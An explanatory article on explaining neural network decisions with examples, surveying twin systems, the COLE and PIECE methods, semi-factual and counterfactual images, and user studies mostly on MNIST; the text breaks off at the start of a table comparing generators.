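# Explaining deep networks with examples and semi-factuals: user understanding, error detection and trust

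## What does it mean to explain a network's decision with an example?

Explanation by example means explaining a machine-learning model's decision by showing a person one or more specific cases, rather than a rule or a list of important features. The case may be a real one from the model's training data, or the person's own case with something changed. The method belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who use them. Much of the work on examples comes from Mark Keane's group at University College Dublin, which has built methods for finding such cases and tested them on people. Producing a case is easier than finding out whether it helps anyone, which requires experiments on users. There are fewer of these experiments than there are methods.

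### From pixels to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes an image, stored as a grid of brightness values, and returns a digit from 0 to 9. A neural network passes those values through successive layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a non-linear function to it, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled images until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The image studies mainly use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

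The numbers that a network computes internally for an input are its latent features. In this literature the term usually refers to the last layer before the output. Write x(i) for the value, or activation, of latent feature i. The network then gives each class c a score:

score(c) = b(c) + w(c,1)·x(1) + w(c,2)·x(2) + …

Here w(c,i) is the weight that connects feature i to class c, and b(c) is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. For the predicted class, each product w(c,i)·x(i) is a feature contribution. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.4 to the score, while a feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2, so the feature with the weaker activation contributes more to this decision.

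Latent features also place each image at a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is where the classifier's answer changes in that space. Between the classes 9 and 4, it is where the two scores tie. The farther an image is from the boundary, the more it can change and still get the same answer.

Showing users the latent features would not explain anything to them, because the features are just a long list of unnamed numbers. Training keeps whatever features help separate the classes, whether or not a person would recognize them as a loop or a stroke. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, add that non-linearity makes all neural networks hard to interpret, and that deep networks are arguably worse than older, shallower ones because their extracted features are so hard to expose. A popular alternative is the saliency map,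 which highlights the pixels that most influence the answer. However, a saliency map holds only for that exact image, and moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

### Opening the model or explaining it afterwards

That warning about saliency maps comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which also drew the distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation that most later work relies on. Transparency concerns how the model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard. A deep network does not, and Lipton points out that neither does a very large tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, and it adds information about the opaque model's decisions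 without changing the model.

Post-hoc explanation does not require giving up predictive accuracy for a simpler model, but the explanation need not describe the process that produced the decision. Lipton compares this with admissions officers who credit a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination. An explanation method tuned to satisfy its audience could likewise produce plausible but misleading explanations.

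Explanation by example, as the Dublin group practises it, is post-hoc. The basic method, which Lipton traces to a 1999 proposal by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is to compute a trained network's latent features for the new case (the query) and find the stored cases whose latent features are closest. These are the query's nearest neighbours, or k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) when the system retrieves a fixed number k of them. A doctor would then learn that the network called a tumour malignant because, by the network's own measure of similarity, it resembles certain earlier tumours. This tells the doctor something about which cases the network groups together, though nothing about the arithmetic. Keane and Kenny's twin systems, which pair a network with a case-retrieval program that uses the network's feature weights, are a developed form of this idea.

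### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who asked for €20,000 but would approve the same applicant for any amount below €14,000 (the figures are invented). The bank can explain the refusal with three different cases.

A factual explanation is a real case that got the same classification as the input: "A past applicant like you asked for this amount, and we refused that loan as well." A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different classification: "If you had asked for €13,900, you would have got the loan." A semi-factual explanation is a changed version that keeps the same classification: "Even if you had asked for as little as €14,100, we would still have refused."

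The past applicant is near the present one on the refusal side of the decision boundary, and choosing that example depends little on exactly where the boundary runs. The counterfactual lies just across the boundary. The semi-factual moves from the applicant towards the boundary but stops short, showing how far a feature can change before the outcome does. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) calls this "headroom". If both altered cases change the same feature of the same applicant, the semi-factual change must be the smaller one. The published illustrations are imprecise about this. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020), the source of the loan example, has the applicant ask for a "slightly lower amount" in both cases, once successfully and once not. This wording works if the cases are separate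 illustrations, but not if they describe the same person.

The three forms also differ in what a person can do with them. A past refusal mostly justifies the decision. The counterfactual gives the applicant a target, and the semi-factual rules out a remedy. Keane and colleagues imagine a farmer who hopes for a better grass yield than the 23 tons a model predicts. The farmer learns that the yield would stay at 23 tons even with twice the fertiliser, and so has a reason not to spread the extra fertiliser.

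The same logic applies to images, but the changes are to shapes. Suppose a network correctly classifies a handwritten 9. A factual explanation shows another 9 from the training data with a similar loop and tail. A semi-factual shows the original 9 with its loop opened at the top so that it begins to look like a 4, although the network still classifies it as a 9. Opening the loop further, until the classification changes to 4, produces a counterfactual. These altered images are synthetic, generated by methods such as Kenny and Keane's PIECE. The alteration has to be visible, because tiny pixel changes can flip the classification while the picture looks the same to a person, who then learns nothing from it. Plausibility, meaning how closely a generated case resembles real data, also matters, because a loan applicant gains little from hearing that an extra million dollars of income would have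 secured the loan.

Examples can also accompany a misclassification, where the classifier's answer differs from the true label. Kenny and Keane show an 8 that a network took for a 3, next to a counterfactual version with a fuller cursive stroke, which the network would have classified as an 8. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network classified a 6 as a 0, and the nearest neighbours were training images that looked like 6s but were labelled 0. An engineer can infer from those neighbours that the training data is faulty. An ordinary user might instead conclude that the mistake was understandable, or even that it was not a mistake.

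### Why researchers expected examples to suit people

Explaining with cases is older than deep learning. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. To price a house, for example, the program finds comparable houses and starts from their sale prices, which also serve as its explanation. Researchers in the field have long claimed that this method has a "natural" transparency because human experts often reason from precedent too, as when doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. In a passage quoted by Keane and Kenny, an Irish group in the 2000s called actual training cases "a powerful and convincing form of explanation".

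Kenny and Keane hoped that explanations using altered cases would feel natural, because psychologists had found that people imagine exceptional events undone without being prompted. For example, people who hear that Bill died in a car crash after taking an unusual route home tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal one. Based on earlier psychological research, Kenny and Keane credited semi-factuals with two further benefits. Bad news may hurt less than it does with a counterfactual, and a decision may come to seem incontestable, which helps to convince people that the classifier is right. This second effect would do harm if it also made the classifier's wrong answers look incontestable.

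After some twenty years of research, few studies had adequately tested the field's central claim, that cases make models easier for people to interpret. Keane and Kenny searched for papers that combined neural networks with case-based reasoning for explanation. They checked 1,102 search results by title and abstract, selected 379 papers and read 90 in full. Under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing", they reported that fewer than five had adequately tested this claim. The finding is usually given as 1%, which fits if the base is the 379 selected papers. Four of the 90 papers read in full would be a little over 4%.

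Research on explainable AI in general also seems to test explanations on people only rarely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, had evaluated an explanation method with people in any way. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. The percentage is probably too low, since the search found only papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five included user evaluations.

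### What a study can measure

Studies can measure whether an explanation helps in several ways, and some that seem to disagree have measured different outcomes. Preference is whether people like an explanation or are satisfied with it. Understanding is the quality of a person's mental model, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, defines as the user's knowledge about the system. Researchers can test understanding by having people work through new cases on their own. Error detection is whether people can tell a misclassification from a correct answer. Trust is a person's stated confidence in the system, usually measured with a questionnaire, and reliance is whether the person accepts or rejects the system's answers.

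The same review describes the hope that explanations will improve mental models and performance, which should in turn produce appropriate trust. These outcomes do not always improve together. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice problem, one group read useful explanations (this person has a long lifespan, so should file later), another read empty ones (filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual), and a third read none. All then took a test without help. The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, against 3.1 years for the group with empty ones. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent on one of three rating scales, and the other two scales were inconclusive. A researcher who had measured only satisfaction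 on that one scale would have missed the difference in learning. The explanations were short texts about a benefits calculator, however, not examples from a network.

Trust and reliance also differ, although older work often grouped them together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. To avoid both, people must tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. How often people agree with a system is not enough to measure whether they do this. Someone who accepts every answer from a classifier that is right 95% of the time, without checking any, will also be right 95% of the time but will catch none of its errors.

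Judgements can also be about a single classification (item-level) or the whole system (system-level). A person may spot a wrong answer and still trust the system, or may come to distrust the system while still judging its individual answers accurately. Ford and Keane (2022) collected both kinds of judgement in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. For each image, participants rated whether the classification was correct and whether the explanation helped. After each block of images, they filled in questionnaires on trust and satisfaction taken from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018).

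The images in the Dublin group's experiments come mostly from MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 pixels square. American census employees and high-school students wrote the originals. Developers normally train on 60,000 images and test on the other 10,000. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), named after the dataset, reports two experiments with 349 people. Digits suit such studies because almost every participant has read them since childhood and can see when the classifier is wrong. The same familiarity makes the task artificial, because people don't need a network's help to read digits.

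MNIST is also easy for machines. Many models exceed 99% accuracy, so researchers have to search for mistakes to show participants. Ford and Keane used a network that was right about 96% of the time and ran it repeatedly to collect enough misclassifications. Each participant saw 21 MNIST items, of which the network had misclassified 9. Participants therefore saw an error rate of 43%, roughly ten times the network's real one, and any trust they reported was in a system that appeared to be wrong almost half the time.

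## How does a twin system choose the examples it shows?

Participants in Ford and Keane's study saw three training images next to each digit to explain the network's answer. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so a program can find a few to support almost any answer, right or wrong. The rule for picking the three images therefore affects what a person can learn from them.

Ford and Keane used a twin system, in which the network and a case-based reasoner work from the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based reasoner, in practice a k-NN search, uses the network's feature weights to find similar cases. Suppose a network predicts house prices from location, floor space and number of rooms. A plain k-NN search counts a difference in rooms as heavily as a difference in location. If the predicted price hardly depends on the number of rooms, the weighted search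 will tend to pick a house in a similar location, even if it has two more rooms.

Keane and Kenny turned this idea into a definition, under which the two parts of a twin system run separately and the second is there to explain the first. This excludes many systems that combine the same two techniques. In some, a network extracts features for a case-based reasoner, which then makes the prediction. In others, such as programs that forecast sea temperatures and oil spills, both parts predict and neither is meant to explain. Of the 90 papers that Keane and Kenny read in full, 34 met the definition, and these described 21 different systems. Keane and colleagues later widened the definition to cover counterfactuals and semi-factuals, and to let the network pass on information other than weights, such as its predictions.

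### Feature weights before deep learning

Chung-Kwan Shin, Sang Chan Park and others at KAIST, a South Korean institute, began building the first twin systems in about 1999 by pairing small neural networks with k-NN search. They started with data on semiconductor yields and moved on to standard test datasets, continuing until about 2007. Researchers must choose how to calculate the importance of each feature, because a network doesn't provide this directly, and the KAIST group compared four methods.

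One of the four, sensitivity, is the average amount the network's prediction changes across the training set when a feature is set to zero. If setting location to zero changed the predicted price by €80,000 on average, and setting the number of rooms to zero changed it by €5,000, location would get sixteen times the weight. Sensitivity and another measure, activity, tended to do best, although the ranking varied between datasets.

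Sensitivity is a global scheme, because every query gets the same weights. A local scheme calculates weights for each query, so the number of rooms can matter much more for a city flat than for a country house. In 2001 Park, Shin and colleagues replaced their earlier constant weights with local ones in *A local weighting method to the integration of neural network*. Keane and Kenny report that the local weights did markedly better in the group's tests. However, the group had trained its network to produce weights rather than predictions, so the method could not explain an existing classifier.

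In 2005, Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham introduced a local scheme that works on an already trained network. They randomly changed a query's features, ran the altered cases through the network, and fitted a linear model to the outputs. They then used the model's coefficients as feature weights in the search for examples. LIME, a popular explanation method from 2016, fits a linear model around the query in the same way.

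### COLE: comparing cases by their contributions

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, used a different method, called Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE). COLE compares cases by their feature contributions, so two cases count as similar if their features contributed to their class scores in similar ways.

The simplest version, COLE-HP, applies when the last layer of features connects directly to the class scores. HP stands for Hadamard product, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, use it as the baseline for a method that prefers typical members of the class. COLE-HP has four steps:

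1. Run every training case through the finished network, and record its last-layer activations and the class that the network predicts for it.
2. Multiply each activation by the weight that connects that feature to the predicted class, and store the resulting list of contributions.
3. Do the same for the query, using the class that the network predicts for the query.
4. Find the stored cases whose contributions are closest to the query's, and show them. The user studies showed three.

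In an invented example, a network has three latent features with weights of 1, 0.1 and −0.5 towards the predicted class. Two stored cases, A and B, have the same predicted class as the query.

| | Activations | Contributions | Distance to query by activations | Distance to query by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 0.3, −0.5) | | |
| Case A | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −0.5) | 3 | 0.3 |
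| Case B | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 0.3, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |

A search on activations returns case B, while a search on contributions returns case A. Case A lacks the second feature, which is the query's most active, but that feature adds only 0.3 to the query's score. Case B has half as much of the first feature as the query, and that feature supplies most of the score. Without the constant, the query scores 1.8, case A 1.5 and case B 0.8.

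For two cases x and y with the same predicted class c, the squared distance between their contributions is:

w(c,1)²·(x(1) − y(1))² + w(c,2)²·(x(2) − y(2))² + …

Because the weights are squared, a feature that counts against the class matters as much as one that counts equally strongly for it. COLE-HP is less local than its name suggests, because all queries with the same predicted class share one set of weights. A digit classifier, for example, has ten sets.

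Many networks have further layers between the latent features and the scores, so no single weight connects a feature to a class. For these networks, Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with three methods more often used to produce saliency maps: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. These methods work backwards from the class score through the layers, dividing the score among the features. A feature's weight can then vary from query to query, but the choice of neighbours depends on how good the estimates are.

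The calculation is fairly quick. Processing the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, took under two hours on a laptop and has to be done only once. After that, weighting a new query took less than 30 seconds, and the search took a fraction of a second.

### How often the twin gives the network's answer

Kenny and Keane compared weighting schemes by treating the k-NN search as a classifier that assigns each query to the class of the neighbours it finds. They measured agreement, which is the share of test cases where this class matches the network's prediction.

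They first removed the training cases the network misclassified, so that every stored label matched the network's prediction. Leaving those cases in lowered agreement but hardly changed the ranking of the schemes. They also chose datasets and test splits on which an unweighted search would perform poorly, so the gaps below are probably wider than they would be on randomly chosen data.

| Dataset | Unweighted k-NN | COLE with DeepLIFT |
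|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 (board positions) | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Nursery applications | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | 0.936 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | 0.895 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 latent features | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
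| CIFAR-10, 1,000 latent features | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a 572-layer network | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

Kenny and Keane trained small networks on the first seven datasets, which are tables of named features, and compared seven weighting schemes. COLE averaged 0.990 with DeepLIFT, 0.987 with integrated gradients and 0.979 with layer-wise relevance propagation, while the unweighted search averaged 0.911. The Korean group's sensitivity measure averaged 0.944. Nugent and Cunningham's local scheme, which Kenny and Keane ran with LIME's code, averaged 0.933, below every global scheme they tested. Kenny and Keane conclude that local schemes do better on average, but that advantage comes entirely from the three versions of COLE.

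Some of the differences between those versions are tiny. The breast cancer scores are all close to multiples of 1/57, which suggests a test set of 57 cases. DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients on that dataset (0.983 against 0.965) would then come from a single case.

On images, the advantage of using contributions instead of activations grew as the task became harder. For MNIST, an unweighted search on activations disagreed with the network on 38 images in 10,000, and COLE reduced this number to one. For the 572-layer network, COLE reduced disagreement from about 30% of images to under 2%.

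Kenny and Keane published further tests in 2021. According to Keane and colleagues, the method has consistently produced good factual explanations for both classification and regression, across a variety of networks. A doctoral thesis from the same university, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), reports that twin systems have the highest fidelity of the leading methods for finding nearest-neighbour explanations.

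### Does the twin share the network's reasons?

Keane and colleagues take the match between the twin's answers and the network's as credible evidence that the twin has "abstracted the ANN's decision-making process" (ANN stands for artificial neural network). If so, the neighbours would show a user why the network answered as it did. But the scores measure only whether the answers agree, and two systems can reach the same answer for different reasons.

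Suppose, as an extreme case, that a search ignores every feature and stores only the network's predicted class for each case. With the misclassified training cases removed, this search would agree with the network perfectly. But for a query that the network classified as a 0, all of the roughly 6,000 stored zeros would be equally near. The search would have to pick among them at random, and the agreement score would be the same whether it showed the user the most relevant zero or the least relevant one.

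COLE uses the network's prediction before it looks for neighbours, because step 3 multiplies the query's activations by the weights for the predicted class. For example, two images might have almost identical activations, (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01), but fall just on either side of a decision boundary. If the weights are (1, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) for the second, the contributions are (2.01, 0) and (0, 2.01). The images were about 0.01 apart by activations and are now 2.8 apart. The multiplication separates the classes, so the search is more likely to return examples from the class the network predicted.

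The results on tabular data give some idea of how much it matters that the network's prediction can decide which weights COLE uses. It does so in three of the seven datasets, which have several classes, and agreement there was perfect. The other four have two classes and a single output, so COLE uses the same output for every case. COLE with DeepLIFT averaged 0.983 on these four, against 0.947 for the unweighted search and 0.966 for the best global scheme. Contributions therefore help even when the prediction doesn't select the weights, though the perfect scores come from the datasets where it does. Kenny and Keane also noticed that agreement was higher with several classes, and suggested that the extra weights in the output layer might be the cause. All the image tests used several classes.

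There is also a mathematical reason why even a complete record of a network's answers would not determine which training cases COLE should show. Adding 1 to the second feature's weight for every class in the invented network raises all of a given image's scores by the same amount, so no prediction changes for any possible image. But the query's contributions become (2, 3.3, −0.5), and case A is now 3.3 away while case B is still 1 away, so the nearest neighbour switches from A to B. Ordinary training tends to keep such shared amounts small, so the switch may be rare in practice.

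Kenny and Keane wrote that finding the best weights is a different aim from testing whether the retrieved cases are good explanations, and they planned user studies for the latter.

Researchers can test the reasons for a prediction more directly by removing something and checking whether the network performs worse. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) did this for parts of images in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. Their method marks the parts of a query that mattered most to the network, then searches its 50 nearest training images for the best-matching parts. When a network classified a leopard as a cheetah, the method linked the leopard's spots and body to similar parts of training cheetahs. When a network classified a zebra as a fence, the method linked the blue background and the grass to training images of fences, apparently because the network had learned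 to associate that scenery with fences.

To check whether the parts marked as important mattered, the researchers covered them in the training images, trained the network further, and measured its accuracy on new images. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 46% after they covered the important parts and 62% after they covered random ones. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the figures were 66% and 68%. These figures come from the settings that gave the widest gaps. The marked parts therefore mattered more than random ones, but only slightly on ImageNet. The experiment did not test whether the search had picked the right images.

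### Why a misread 6 comes with zeros

When the network misclassifies an image, the selection rule tends to retrieve examples of the wrongly predicted class. In Keane and Kenny's example, the network reads a 6 as a 0 and the neighbours are all labelled 0, which follows almost automatically from the method. Because the network predicted 0, COLE multiplies the query's activations by the weights for 0. It does the same with the activations of the stored zeros, but multiplies those of the stored sixes by the weights for 6. The search therefore finds zeros whose contributions follow the same pattern as the query's. If the training data includes zeros with something like the stem of a 6, those are likely to be the nearest.

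The neighbours would share the network's answer whether or not it was right, so their agreement is not evidence that it is correct. Their shapes are more informative. If the three nearest zeros were plain ovals, the mismatch with the query would be easy to see. Kenny and Keane call the mistake reasonable when the neighbours look like the query, as they did here. In the Dublin group's experiments, people who saw neighbours of this kind rated the errors as slightly less wrong.

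It is less clear what is wrong with the training images. *Play MNIST For Me!* attributes the error to mislabelled data, which would mean the neighbours are 6s with the wrong label. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe them as zeros that look very like cursive 6s, which would mean the labels are right and the handwriting is unusual. An engineer would correct the labels in the first case and might collect more examples in the second. The neighbours identify which images to check, but someone still has to find out which digit the writer meant.

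The published examples also come from errors that are easy to explain this way. For every misclassification in *Play MNIST For Me!*, the network had chosen a close alternative to the correct class. If an image did not resemble the wrong class, it might have no similar-looking neighbours there, and the three images shown would then explain much less.

### Other ways to find the training examples

The older alternative is to search on activations alone, as Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Their paper gave no detailed results or user trials. Keane and colleagues say most post-hoc methods for finding examples still work this way.

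An activation search does not use the network's answer, so it can return neighbours from a different class. In the CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 latent features, the nearest training image belonged to a different class from the network's answer about 22% of the time. Such a neighbour fails as an explanation, since resembling a dog is no reason to classify an image as a cat. It could still be useful as a warning that the image lies in a region where the classes mix, if such disagreements turn out to be more common when the network is wrong. The agreement scores cannot be used to check this, because every disagreement with the network is scored as a fault, even when the neighbour has the right label.

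Influence functions, a technique from statistics, start from a causal question: how would the network's performance on this query change if a given training case had been left out? Retraining the network once for every training case would answer it, at enormous cost. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished network instead. For a training set of n cases, the estimated change in the query's loss (a measure of how wrong the network is) when training case z is removed is:

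(1/n) · g(query)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on one case changes with each of the network's weights. H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. A positive result means that removing z would increase the loss on the query.

If the loss for the misread 6 is measured against the true label, the training images with strongly negative results would be those that pushed the network towards 0. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs those images more than lookalikes. They may mean little to an ordinary user, because an influential image need not resemble the query. The estimates can also be poor for deep networks, whose loss does not have the simple shape that the formula assumes. H has one row and one column for every weight, so researchers must approximate it, and the approximations get rougher for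 a language model with billions of weights.

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses example attribution, which gives each training example a weight so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction. If three past loans have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two defaulted (label 1) while the third did not (label 0), the predicted risk of default is 0.8. The weights show a user how much each case counts, which a list of three unranked neighbours would not. Here too, matching the prediction is not enough to identify the network's reasons, because many different sets of weights over thousands of examples would give the same total.

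Researchers have also built twin systems outside Dublin and for models other than neural networks. Bayrak and Bach, in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built one in Norway that uses feature attributions. If a case-based twin agrees closely with the original model, the original may not be needed. *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush* (2022) argues this using a model that predicts flight delays. The model was a set of decision trees, and its feature importances became global weights for a case-based reasoner, which could then make predictions without it. COLE's k-NN search could not replace a network this way, because it cannot calculate a query's contributions until the network has processed the query.

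## How are counterfactual and semi-factual images generated?

A twin system retrieves images that already exist. Nobody has a picture of one particular handwritten 9 redrawn as a 4, so a program has to make it. The obvious method is to search for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the network's answer. Starting from an image x, the program looks for an image x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(x′, target class)

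The loss is low when the network puts x′ in the target class, and λ sets how much weight the loss gets relative to keeping x′ close to x. The method suits loan applications, which have a few features, each meaningful to the applicant. The smallest change that puts an image in the target class, however, is often invisible.

A search for the smallest change that flips a network's answer can produce a change that a person can hardly see. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose the class 9 leads the class 4 by 1.5 points, and each pixel can shift this gap by 0.05 points per unit of brightness (invented figures). Changing 31 pixels from black to white, roughly a short pen stroke, would shift the gap by 1.55 points and flip the answer. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.04 each, which adds a faint haze, would shift it by 1.57 points and also flip the answer. If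 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, the stroke is 5.6 from the original image and the haze is only 1.1, so the search would choose the haze.

Researchers call such images adversarial examples and usually study them as a security problem. They are useless as explanations, and even a small change that people can see may look wrong. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, a 2026 paper on medical images, acknowledges that minimal changes identify features important to the classifier, but argues that the resulting image is not believable.

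### How PIECE changes an image

Kenny and Keane designed PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations) to make changes that people can see and that look natural. PIECE looks for whatever is unusual about the image as a member of the other class, and makes it usual. It edits the network's latent features instead of the pixels, and then needs a second network to turn the edited features back into a picture. That second network is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, z, into an image, and the other network tries to tell its images from real ones. PIECE has six steps:

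1. Find the list z from which the generator produces an image as close as possible to the query.
2. Choose the counterfactual class. If the network misclassified the query, PIECE uses the true label. If the network was right, PIECE pushes the image away from its current class and takes the first class that the network switches to.
3. For each latent feature, work out which values are normal in the counterfactual class, using the training images.
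4. Flag the query's value as exceptional if its probability in that class is below 0.05.
5. Take the exceptional features that count against the counterfactual class, and replace their values with the ones expected for that class.
6. Search for a new list z′ whose image gives the network latent features as close as possible to the edited ones, and show that image.

Step 3 needs an unusual kind of distribution. The last layer of these networks replaces negative sums with zero, so many features are exactly zero for many images. An ordinary bell curve would fit such data badly. PIECE uses a hurdle distribution, which first models whether a feature is active at all and then models how large it is when active. If θ is the probability that the feature is active, and F is the cumulative distribution of its positive values, the probability of a value no greater than x is

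P(X ≤ x) = (1 − θ) + θ · F(x)

A feature can be exceptional in four ways. It may be zero in a class where it is nearly always active, or active in a class where it is nearly always zero. It may also be active, as expected, but unusually weak or unusually strong.

### One feature worked through

Suppose the network classifies a digit as a 9, which scores 2.0 points higher than 4, and PIECE has chosen 4 as the counterfactual class. One latent feature is active in 98% of training 4s. When active, it follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The query's value is 0.9, which is 2.6 standard deviations below that mean, so F(0.9) is about 0.004. The probability of a value this low among 4s is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 0.024. This is under 0.05, so the value is exceptional.

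The feature's weight towards 4 is 0.5, so its low value reduces the score for 4. PIECE therefore raises the value to the expected 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, which increases the score for 4 by 1.02. If the feature's weight towards 9 is −0.1, the score for 9 falls by 0.20, and 9's lead over 4 shrinks from 2.0 to 0.78. If the weight towards 4 had been negative, the low value would already have favoured 4, and PIECE would not have changed it.

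Suppose two more exceptional features count against 4, and that correcting them narrows the gap by 0.5 and 0.9. After the second correction, 9 still leads by 0.28, but after the third, 4 leads by 0.62. PIECE produces a semi-factual by making the corrections one at a time and stopping at the last point where the answer is still 9, which here is after two. It makes all three to produce a counterfactual.

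If there were a fourth exceptional feature, PIECE would correct it too, even though the answer had already changed. Keane and colleagues write that a good counterfactual should take the user just over the decision boundary. PIECE can go well past it, which makes the result a more typical 4 but less similar to the original 9. Correcting every exceptional feature might also fail to change the answer, since the unexceptional ones may still favour the old class. The final search can introduce a further mismatch, because the generator may be unable to produce an image with exactly the edited features. The generated image therefore has to go back through the classifier to confirm its class.

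### What the two experiments measured

In their first experiment, Kenny and Keane generated counterfactuals for 163 MNIST test images and 60 images from CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. The MNIST images included some the network had misclassified and some it had only just got right. The rival methods included a plain minimal edit, which stops as soon as the network's answer changes, a constrained version of that edit, and two methods from earlier papers. The first of these, the contrastive explanation method (CEM), looks for a small, sparse change and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to keep the result realistic. The second, Proto-CF, also moves the image towards a typical member of the target class.

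There is no direct measure of plausibility, so Kenny and Keane used several substitutes. One was the distance from the generated image to the nearest training case, which on MNIST was 0.41 for PIECE and about 1.0 for the other methods. Another was whether the classifier still put the image in the target class when random units were switched off, which tests whether the classification is stable or depends on a few odd features. A third compared how well two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class, could reconstruct the image. Kenny and Keane also tested whether the generated images could replace real training images for a k-NN classifier.

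The distance result is only limited evidence that the images look plausible, because it measures distance between latent features. PIECE replaces unusual latent features with typical ones, so its results should be close to real cases in that space, while the minimal edit isn't designed to do this. A low distance confirms that the generator rendered the edited features, but a person might still find the image odd. In the 2021 conference version, Kenny and Keane described the counterfactuals as "highly plausible", a slightly softer claim than in the 2020 preprint.

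The second experiment tested semi-factuals on 60 MNIST images. A semi-factual is more informative the further it gets from the original without changing the answer. PIECE's semi-factuals lay further from the originals than those of the other methods, a result that Aryal and Keane (2023) repeat in *"Even If" Explanations*, their survey of the field. But the greater distance made them less plausible. An unchanged 9 is plausible but uninformative, while a 9 that is about to become a 4 lies in a region where real digits are scarce. Neither experiment involved human participants, so they could not show how much implausibility users would accept for a more informative image. Eoin Delaney and colleagues later compared machine-made counterfactuals with edits that people drew themselves.

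### An explanation for errors that someone has already found

PIECE needs the correct label to choose its target class when the network makes a mistake, which limits where it can be used. If the network mistakes an 8 for a 3, PIECE targets 8 because the image is labelled 8 in the dataset. An engineer reviewing known errors has these labels, but a doctor or loan officer using the network to predict them does not.

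Without labels, PIECE would have to treat every answer as correct and move to whichever class came first. For the misread 8, that class might be 8 or 5. Even if it were 8, the user could not take the counterfactual as a sign of error, because a correctly classified 3 also has a nearest alternative, and PIECE will produce an image of that too. The only possible clue is how small the change looks, and PIECE was not built or tested to measure that.

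The rule also affects user studies. A counterfactual that aims at the true label gives participants the right answer along with the explanation. If they then mark the classification as wrong, they may be relying on the label rather than the explanation.

How to choose the target class was still unsettled in 2026, when Kareem, Bosman and colleagues examined the question in a reproducibility study, *Does Target Class Matter?* They say it is still hard to generate counterfactuals that are both plausible and accurate.

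### Faster generators and medical images

PIECE also depends on a generator that can reproduce the query. If the first step finds a slightly different 9, the user sees changes that have nothing to do with the decision. Zhao, Leake and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Generating Counterfactual Images* while testing CVC, a faster alternative to PIECE. They ran PIECE on the MNIST misclassifications from Kenny and Keane's experiment, once with accurate starting points found in advance and once with a search for them during the test.

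| Method | Seconds per image | Structural similarity to the original (1 = identical) |
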